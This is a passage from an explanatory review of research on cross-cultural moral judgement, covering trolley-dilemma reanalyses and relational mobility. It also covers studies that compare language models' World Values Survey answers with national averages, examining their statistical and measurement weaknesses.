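Within months, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson published a reanalysis that fitted a multilevel model to 182,780 individual decisions instead of country averages. Relational mobility no longer predicted sacrifice in Switch or Loop, but it became a stronger predictor in Footbridge.

The original team, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, accepts in *Reply to Claessens et al* that this may be right. All the experiments they knew of that found a bad impression used Footbridge or a similar dilemma, such as smothering a crying baby to hide from enemy soldiers. Two experiments that used only Switch found none, although their participants were all North American. If only the Footbridge sacrifice makes people look untrustworthy, relational mobility should matter only for that dilemma.

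This fits the new results well, but nobody predicted it. The original theory had seemed to explain all three correlations. The revised theory explains the one that survived, but something else must now explain why countries differ on Switch and Loop, which Awad and colleagues call a "mystery". A new experiment on how people in Japan or China judge someone who pulls the switch would test the revised theory better than another analysis of the same data.

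The reply also points out that the two analyses "differed in many respects". For example, the reanalysis included countries with fewer than 200 participants, which the original excluded. The change in results therefore can't be attributed to the multilevel model alone. To isolate the model's effect, one would have to run it on the original countries, then add the others separately.

Even in a multilevel model, each country has only one relational mobility score, so the slope comes from comparing countries, not individuals, however many decisions the model includes. An individual-level test would require asking participants how easily they could replace their friends, then comparing the decisions of people in the same country who gave different answers. Such a test should have plenty of variation to work with, since relational mobility differs far more within countries than between them.

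### Individualism in 45 countries

To test the role of individualism with new data, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) recruited 27,502 people in 45 countries for *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to fit an explanation to the results afterwards.

The dilemmas varied in whether the person had to use physical force and whether the victim's death was the means of saving the others or a side effect. Physical force made the sacrifice less acceptable in Western, Eastern and Southern countries. In the Western countries, it reduced acceptability more when the death was also the means of saving the others. Evidence for this combined effect was inconclusive in the Eastern and Southern countries, but it became strong in the Southern countries when the analysis included people who already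 knew the trolley problem.

Bago and colleagues expected both factors to matter more in collectivist cultures, partly because people there report more guilt and shame. They also expected collectivists to be less willing to sacrifice one person to save several. They found no strong association between individualism or collectivism and moral judgement.

The lack of a strong association in Bago and colleagues' data doesn't contradict the Moral Machine's correlation of .50 between individualism and sparing more lives. Choosing which group a car hits is different from judging whether it is acceptable to push someone off a bridge, and a weak association could still exist. But the result is evidence against reading the .50 as a sign that individualists are generally more willing to sacrifice one person for the greater good. Bago and colleagues also asked participants about their own individualism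 and collectivism, so their data allow comparisons between people in the same country, which Hofstede's national scores do not.

The main weakness is the small sample left after exclusions. The rules removed 80.6% of participants from the main analysis, mostly because they already knew the trolley problem, and the trolley test of the combined effect had only 323 people from Eastern countries. Bago and colleagues also ran versions with fewer exclusions, but confusion was more common among Eastern participants, 19.4% of whom were flagged for it, compared with 9.4% of Western ones. If confusion on the Moral Machine followed a similar pattern, it would have weakened the measured preferences more in the East and exaggerated some of the differences between countries.

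### Relational mobility and everyday wrongs

If relational mobility shaped moral judgement in general, it should also affect views on more ordinary behaviour. In *Partner choice does not predict prosociality across countries*, Claessens and Kyritsis (2022) combined country scores for relational mobility with World Values Survey and European Values Study answers from 54,728 people in 32 countries. They started from a different theory, that people who can choose their partners freely have to compete for them by being cooperative. They therefore predicted that people in countries with high relational mobility would be stricter about cheating.

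Relational mobility did not clearly predict how justifiable people found any of four actions: claiming benefits without being entitled to them, dodging a fare, cheating on taxes and accepting a bribe. The estimates pointed towards stricter judgement for benefits and bribes and more lenient judgement for fares and taxes, but all four intervals included zero. The models allowed for similarity between countries that are close together or speak related languages, and adding controls for environmental hardship and traditional farming changed the results little.

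The result concerns cheating, so the Footbridge finding could still be right. But the result makes relational mobility less plausible as a general explanation for moral differences between countries. In countries with higher mobility, people trusted their families less and people of other nationalities more, but mobility had no clear relation with trust in people generally. An earlier study had reported such a relation from country-level correlations, but only after leaving out Hungary and the Latin American countries.

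Claessens and Kyritsis are confident that the lack of a general relation is real, and they argue that large samples in a multilevel design allow claims about individual psychology in its social context. But their study, like the trolley reanalysis, has only one relational mobility score per country, so it provides little evidence about whether a person with many possible friends judges tax cheats differently from a neighbour with few.

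## Comparing language models with national averages

Every country score in the Moral Machine studies came from people's answers. To compare a language model with countries, researchers score each country by how closely its people's answers match the model's. They correlate these scores with national statistics such as income, then describe the model in terms of the countries that score highest.

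### *Which Humans?*

The best-known study of this kind is *Which Humans?*, a 2023 preprint by Atari, Xue and colleagues. They objected to claims that language models perform like "humans" and asked which humans were meant. They gave questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey to a model they identify only as GPT and collected 1,000 answers to each, about as many as a national survey collects. After cleaning, they had data on 262 variables for GPT and for 94,278 people in 65 national samples.

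The analysis uses two correlations, one built on the other. The first gives each country a similarity score. If $\bar{y}_{jk}$ is the average answer to question $k$ in country $j$, and $g_k$ is GPT's average answer, the score is

$$s_j = \text{corr}_k\big(\bar{y}_{jk},\, g_k\big)$$

Each data point in this correlation is a question. The second correlation compares the scores $s_j$ with other national figures, so each of its data points is a country.

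| National figure | Correlation with similarity to GPT |
|---|---|
| Cultural distance from the United States (49 countries) | −.70 |
| Human development | .85 |
| Income per person (logarithm) | .85 |
| Share of people who use the internet | .69 |

Atari and colleagues also used the rankings instead of the raw figures and found a correlation of −.72. A multilevel model meant to allow for similarity between nearby countries gave a slope of −.90 with a standard error of .16. The model groups countries by region, which leaves some of that similarity uncorrected, so the standard error is probably too small. But the slope is more than five times the standard error, so only a large correction would make the relation disappear.

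In a grouping of countries by how similar their answers were, GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a cluster that included Canada, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. It was farthest from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

### What the correlations support

These results support the claim that GPT's answers were more like the average answers in richer and more developed countries. The correlation with income is better evidence for this than the more famous correlation of −.70 with cultural distance from the United States, which partly results from how that distance is measured. Cultural distance is also calculated from World Values Survey answers, so if GPT's answers are close to the American averages, countries far from those averages will mostly be far from GPT too, just as most cities far from Boston are far from New York. National income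 is measured separately from the survey, so it doesn't have to follow the same pattern.

The preprint goes further when it concludes that language models "acquire a WEIRD psychology". WEIRD stands for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic, and describes the societies that psychologists have studied most. The survey comparison can't show that GPT thinks like a person from one of these societies, because it compares GPT with national averages rather than with individuals. GPT could match the Dutch averages on all 262 variables without resembling any Dutch respondent.

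In a separate test of thinking style, Atari and colleagues gave GPT 20 sets of three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and asked which two were most closely related. People in WEIRD societies more often pair hair with beard, which belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, which are used together. Over 1,100 runs, GPT's choices were closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. This shows a similarity on one task. Na and colleagues found that people's results on one test of cognitive style hardly predict their results on another, and there is no obvious reason to expect a model's results to be more consistent.

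Atari and colleagues consider training text from WEIRD populations the most likely cause, but a correlation between countries can't test that. Richer countries produce more text but also differ from poorer ones in many other ways. The human ratings used to train models could also push their answers in the same direction.

Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values Prevail?*, tried to test the explanation with GPT-3.5 Instruct, 64 countries and territories and 47 questions about social values. Since OpenAI doesn't publish the origin of its training text, they used three stand-ins for it. The number of internet users in a country, the most direct measure of how many people could have written the text, was unrelated to how well the model matched that country. The percentage of people online didn't explain the pattern either. Internet freedom, a rating of access and censorship, accounted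 for roughly a quarter of the relation between the model's match and income, and a third of the relation between the match and being Western. Free countries have much else in common, so even that part may have another cause. Training the same model on different mixes of text and asking it the same questions would be a far better test.

The 2023 study tested only GPT, but the trade-press article *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (MacAndrew, 2026) presents its result as a finding about language models in general.

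### The same averages from different answers

Suppose four people in a country rate how justifiable divorce and abortion are on a scale of 1 to 10, and two models each answer both questions four times.

| | Ratings of divorce and abortion | Average for each question |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2 and 2, 2 and 2, 8 and 8, 8 and 8 | 5 |
| Model A | 5 and 5, every time | 5 |
| Model B | 2 and 8, 8 and 2, 2 and 8, 8 and 2 | 5 |

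Both models match the country's averages exactly. Model A gives an answer that nobody in the country gave. Model B has the right spread of answers to each question, but it combines them in a way that no one there does. Comparing averages can't reveal either problem, and comparing the percentages for each question would reveal only the first.

Real models show something like both problems. Abels and colleagues asked models to answer as a "typical person", without naming a country. The answers fell in the Catholic European zone of the Inglehart–Welzel map and were much more concentrated than those of human respondents.

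Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, also checked combinations of answers. Four small open models from different developers answered 143 World Values Survey questions, with the whole questionnaire in one conversation. This let Libovický treat each conversation as one respondent and compare how answers correlate across conversations with how they correlate across real people.

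A version of Mistral that explained each answer before giving it came closest to the American averages. With answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, its mean squared difference from those averages was .022, compared with .009 between the United States and the United Kingdom and .069 between Germany and Iran. By this standard, Mistral was about as close to Americans as some Western countries are to each other. But the distance between its pattern of correlations and the American one was 1.62, while the distances between pairs of countries ranged from .64 to .95. Mistral's answers were too strongly correlated with one another, especially on social and political attitudes. All four models were further from the human pattern of correlations than any two countries were from each other.

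### A bias that may belong to no country

If models combine answers in ways that no population does, "closest to the United States" may be a poor description of them. *Machine Bias* (2025) instead describes models' answers to opinion polls as having a strong bias and little variation on each topic, with the bias changing at random from one topic to the next. By contrast, a model with something like a nationality should lean towards the same countries on both divorce and immigration.

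*Which Humans?* contains some support for this view. Atari and colleagues reduced the 262 survey variables to a smaller number of components, and GPT was an outlier compared with all the human populations on the third and fourth. They describe GPT as an outlier whose nearest neighbours are WEIRD societies, which is more careful than saying that it resembles them.

A purely random bias doesn't fit the evidence either. The same preprint reports similar patterns in separate comparisons on six sets of questions, including trust, economic values and political attitudes, with GPT particularly close to WEIRD populations on politics. Random errors also wouldn't produce a correlation of .85 with national income.

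The two views are compatible if a model has a large error on each topic and a small lean towards rich countries across all of them. Averaged over 262 variables, the errors partly cancel out and the lean becomes visible. But someone who asks the model about euthanasia gets its error on that topic, which may be large and in any direction.

### Asking in other languages

*Which Humans?* tested one model. Later studies have tested others, often asking the questions in several languages to see whether a model's answers in Danish, say, resemble those of Danes.

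In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested three of Google's Gemma models and three from OpenAI, the newest being GPT-4o, in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine surveying a group of people about a topic and to write down the replies, rather than give its own opinion. Another model then sorted the replies into "for" and "against". The alignment score is the rank correlation, across topics, between the share of imagined people in favour and the share of real survey respondents in favour.

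The best scores were only about .4. Most pairs of countries in the study correlate at between .7 and .95, so on this measure every model resembled the people it should have matched less than most countries resemble one another.

They then used a multilevel model to find what predicts alignment. Gemma models that were better at a language were also better aligned with its speakers, in all four languages. For OpenAI's models this held only in English, and the more capable models were less aligned in Dutch. A model's consistency in repeating its own stances when asked again (coefficient .62) was a stronger predictor than its language ability.

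Noise lowers any correlation, which explains part of that last result. If the reliability of a model's answers rises from .25 to .64, its observed alignment rises by 60%, even though its underlying views are the same. The low scores may therefore reflect unstable answers as much as a real difference in values.

The models' bias toward American values depended on the language, so a single figure for how American a model is would hide this variation. When asked in English, all six models were closer to American values than to those of English speakers generally. In Dutch, five of the six were closer to Americans than to the Dutch. The corresponding number was three in Danish and zero in Portuguese.

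Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, come closest to the moral questions discussed so far. They asked GPT-4o-mini to rate 13 of the actions on the "justifiable" list, ten times in each language that the World Values Survey or European Values Study had used. They weighted the languages by their share of each country's interviews and compared the result with that country's averages. The match was best for English-speaking and Western European countries, but the errors differed by subject:

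| Subject | How GPT-4o-mini's ratings compared with people's |
|---|---|
| Cheating on taxes, bribes, fares and benefits | Much stricter almost everywhere, with little difference between countries |
| Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Bunched together near the range of WEIRD countries |
| Political violence | Generally more permissive, with larger differences between countries than people show |

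The first and last rows are hard to describe as Western bias. People in nearly every country, Western or not, rate political violence as less justifiable than the model does. The middle row fits that description, though the text is inconsistent about the direction. It describes the model as more restrictive than people outside the WEIRD countries, but a model whose ratings cluster near those of the more accepting WEIRD countries should usually be less restrictive.

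The model's ratings depend only on language, so they are the same for Argentina, Mexico and the ten other countries and territories where all interviews were in Spanish. Seven countries surveyed in Arabic, from Morocco to Iraq, share another set of ratings. If average views on divorce differ between Morocco and Lebanon, the model must be wrong about at least one of them. A cross-national correlation also counts the model's single set of Spanish ratings 12 times, once for each country or territory.

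A language is a doubtful stand-in for a culture. *Clash of Languages* (2026) measured how models' political neutrality shifts across 16 languages and tested whether languages with similar shifts fall into the same groups as on the political scientist Samuel Huntington's map of civilizations. On an index where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance, the median across 330 reasonable versions of the analysis was .03. The gap between two languages on one topic could shrink or reverse on another. Newer models also respond to language differently from one another. In Jeripity Venkata's advice audit, using the local language made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more collectivist and Gemini 2.5 Flash more individualist, and had no real effect on GPT-5.4.

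### Rich or democratic?

Qi and colleagues put all five WEIRD characteristics into one regression and found that only Rich and Western predicted how well GPT-3.5 Instruct matched a country. Rich was the stronger predictor. The model matched East Asian countries and Russia relatively well, which also suggests that being Western isn't the only factor.

Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, found nearly the opposite. They ranked countries by their similarity to each of five models and used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, to compare that ranking with the ranking on each WEIRD characteristic. Democratic had the strongest correlation for every model, and Rich had one of the weakest. For GPT-3.5, τ was .42 for Democratic and .17 for Rich. Kendall's τ tends to be lower than an ordinary correlation, but if the data follow a bell curve, a τ of .17 corresponds to an ordinary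 correlation of about .26, which is still far below the .85 for income in *Which Humans?*.

The studies used different questions and different measures of similarity. Qi and colleagues' measure accounts for the order of the options, so answering 2 instead of 1 is a small error and answering 10 is a large one. Zhou and colleagues' measure treats both errors alike. Both groups tested a version of GPT-3.5 on the same wave of the same survey, so a claim that a model favours "rich" or "democratic" countries may depend mostly on the choice of questions and measure.

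Zhou and colleagues also tested whether less WEIRD models are more likely to give answers that conflict with human rights. Three language models judged each answer against several human rights documents, and a majority vote determined whether it conflicted with them. The table gives the results for the United Nations declaration and the declaration of ASEAN, an association of Southeast Asian states.

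| Model | τ with Western | τ with Democratic | Answers violating the UN declaration | Answers violating the ASEAN declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .28 | .42 | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4 | .25 | .40 | 11.9% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3 | .23 | .38 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| Qwen | .14 | .30 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| BLOOM | .11 | .30 | 15.6% | 14.2% |

They conclude that the risk of discriminatory answers rises as models represent more cultures. This conclusion rests mainly on comparing GPT-4 with BLOOM and Qwen, the two least WEIRD models. But GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD of the five, did about as badly as Qwen. Across all five models, the average τ for the five characteristics correlates at −.57 with violations of the UN declaration and at +.55 with violations of the ASEAN declaration, but five cases are too few for either figure to show much. The judges also disagreed with human annotators on 9% of a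 sample of 150 answers, an error rate larger than the differences between the models.

Even if the correlation were reliable, differences in how randomly the models answer could explain it. A model that answers more randomly would look less like WEIRD countries and agree with more discriminatory statements, without representing any other culture better.

### When the question format changes

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how the format of the answer options affects the responses of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large to questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They listed the options in ascending or descending order, and asked the model to reply with either the option's label or its full text. Neither change affects what the question means, but the model's overall average often moved by more than the standard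 deviation between countries in the human data (.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

A model's apparent preference can disappear when it is offered a neutral option. An earlier study made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in one country and lives in another, and concluded that it valued American lives less than Chinese ones, and Chinese lives less than Pakistani ones. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries. GPT-4o again favoured some countries when it had no neutral option, but chose "no preference" for every pair when it could. Forced choices may still reveal a real tendency, but the ordering describes what the model does when it cannot treat lives equally.

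The comparison also depends on how researchers draw answers from the model. Many studies use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word, while chatbots normally sample from several probable words. When Libovický switched Mistral's best set-up to greedy decoding, its mean squared difference from the American averages rose from .022 to .188, far more than the difference between Germany and Iran. The decoding method alone can therefore make a model that looks similar to the United States look unlike any country in the study. Libovický recommends at least 100 samples per question, whereas most of the earlier studies he reviewed used one to ten.

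Other results look much more stable. Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options and changed the worked examples in their prompts, then recalculated how closely each of their models matched each of 66 countries. For every model, the new country scores correlated with the old ones at .966 to .998.

These results are less contradictory than they look. Khan and colleagues measured how far a model's answers move, while Liu and colleagues measured whether the same countries still score high. Averaging over 144 questions also cancels out shifts that go up on some questions and down on others, so a country's average score can be fairly reliable even when the answer to any single question is not. Liu and colleagues also showed each model five examples before asking it to state percentages for all the options, which probably steadies the output.

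### What remains of a country ranking

A correlation of .986 between two sets of scores, the lowest figure for DeepSeek-R1 in these tests, still leaves room for countries to change places. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the country scores in both sets, the typical change in one country's score relative to the others is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)} = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-.986)} \approx .17\,\sigma$$

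If $\sigma$ is about .025, which is plausible for scores that run from .786 to .897, the typical change is .004. The United States came first with .8972 and Chile second with .8948, a difference of .0024, so a different order of options could easily put Chile first. Egypt would stay at or near the bottom. The data support the conclusion that DeepSeek-R1's answers are closer to American than to Egyptian ones, but they don't establish which country it matches best.

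Changing the measure can distort the comparison more than changing the prompt. Suppose a model always answers 5 on a ten-point question. In one country, half the people answer 5 and half answer 6. In another, half answer 1 and half answer 9. By average, the model matches the second country exactly and misses the first by half a point. But half the people in the first country gave the model's answer, and no one in the second did. In Libovický's tests, a measure based on averages and one based on the full distribution of answers correlated at only .465. The correlation was .832 for Mistral and .276 for Llama 3, so a researcher can't assume that a check on one model holds for another.

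A country can also rank high because its answers are close to the average across all countries. Liu and colleagues used that average as a baseline. Chile's answers are closer to it than to DeepSeek-R1's, so they count Chile as under-represented even though it ranks second of 66. They also suggest that DeepSeek-R1 reflects an average view across countries, because the countries near the top had such similar scores.

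A ranking applies to one model at one time, compared with one set of countries. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) repeats the comparison with the Inglehart–Welzel map for models including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using ten versions of the instructions for each prompt tone. It includes the 88 countries with complete data, while the study it replicates had 107. The map's axes come from the country averages, so leaving out 19 countries can move a model on the map even if its answers stay the same. The paper also gives the dates of its queries, since companies can update a model without renaming it or announcing the change.
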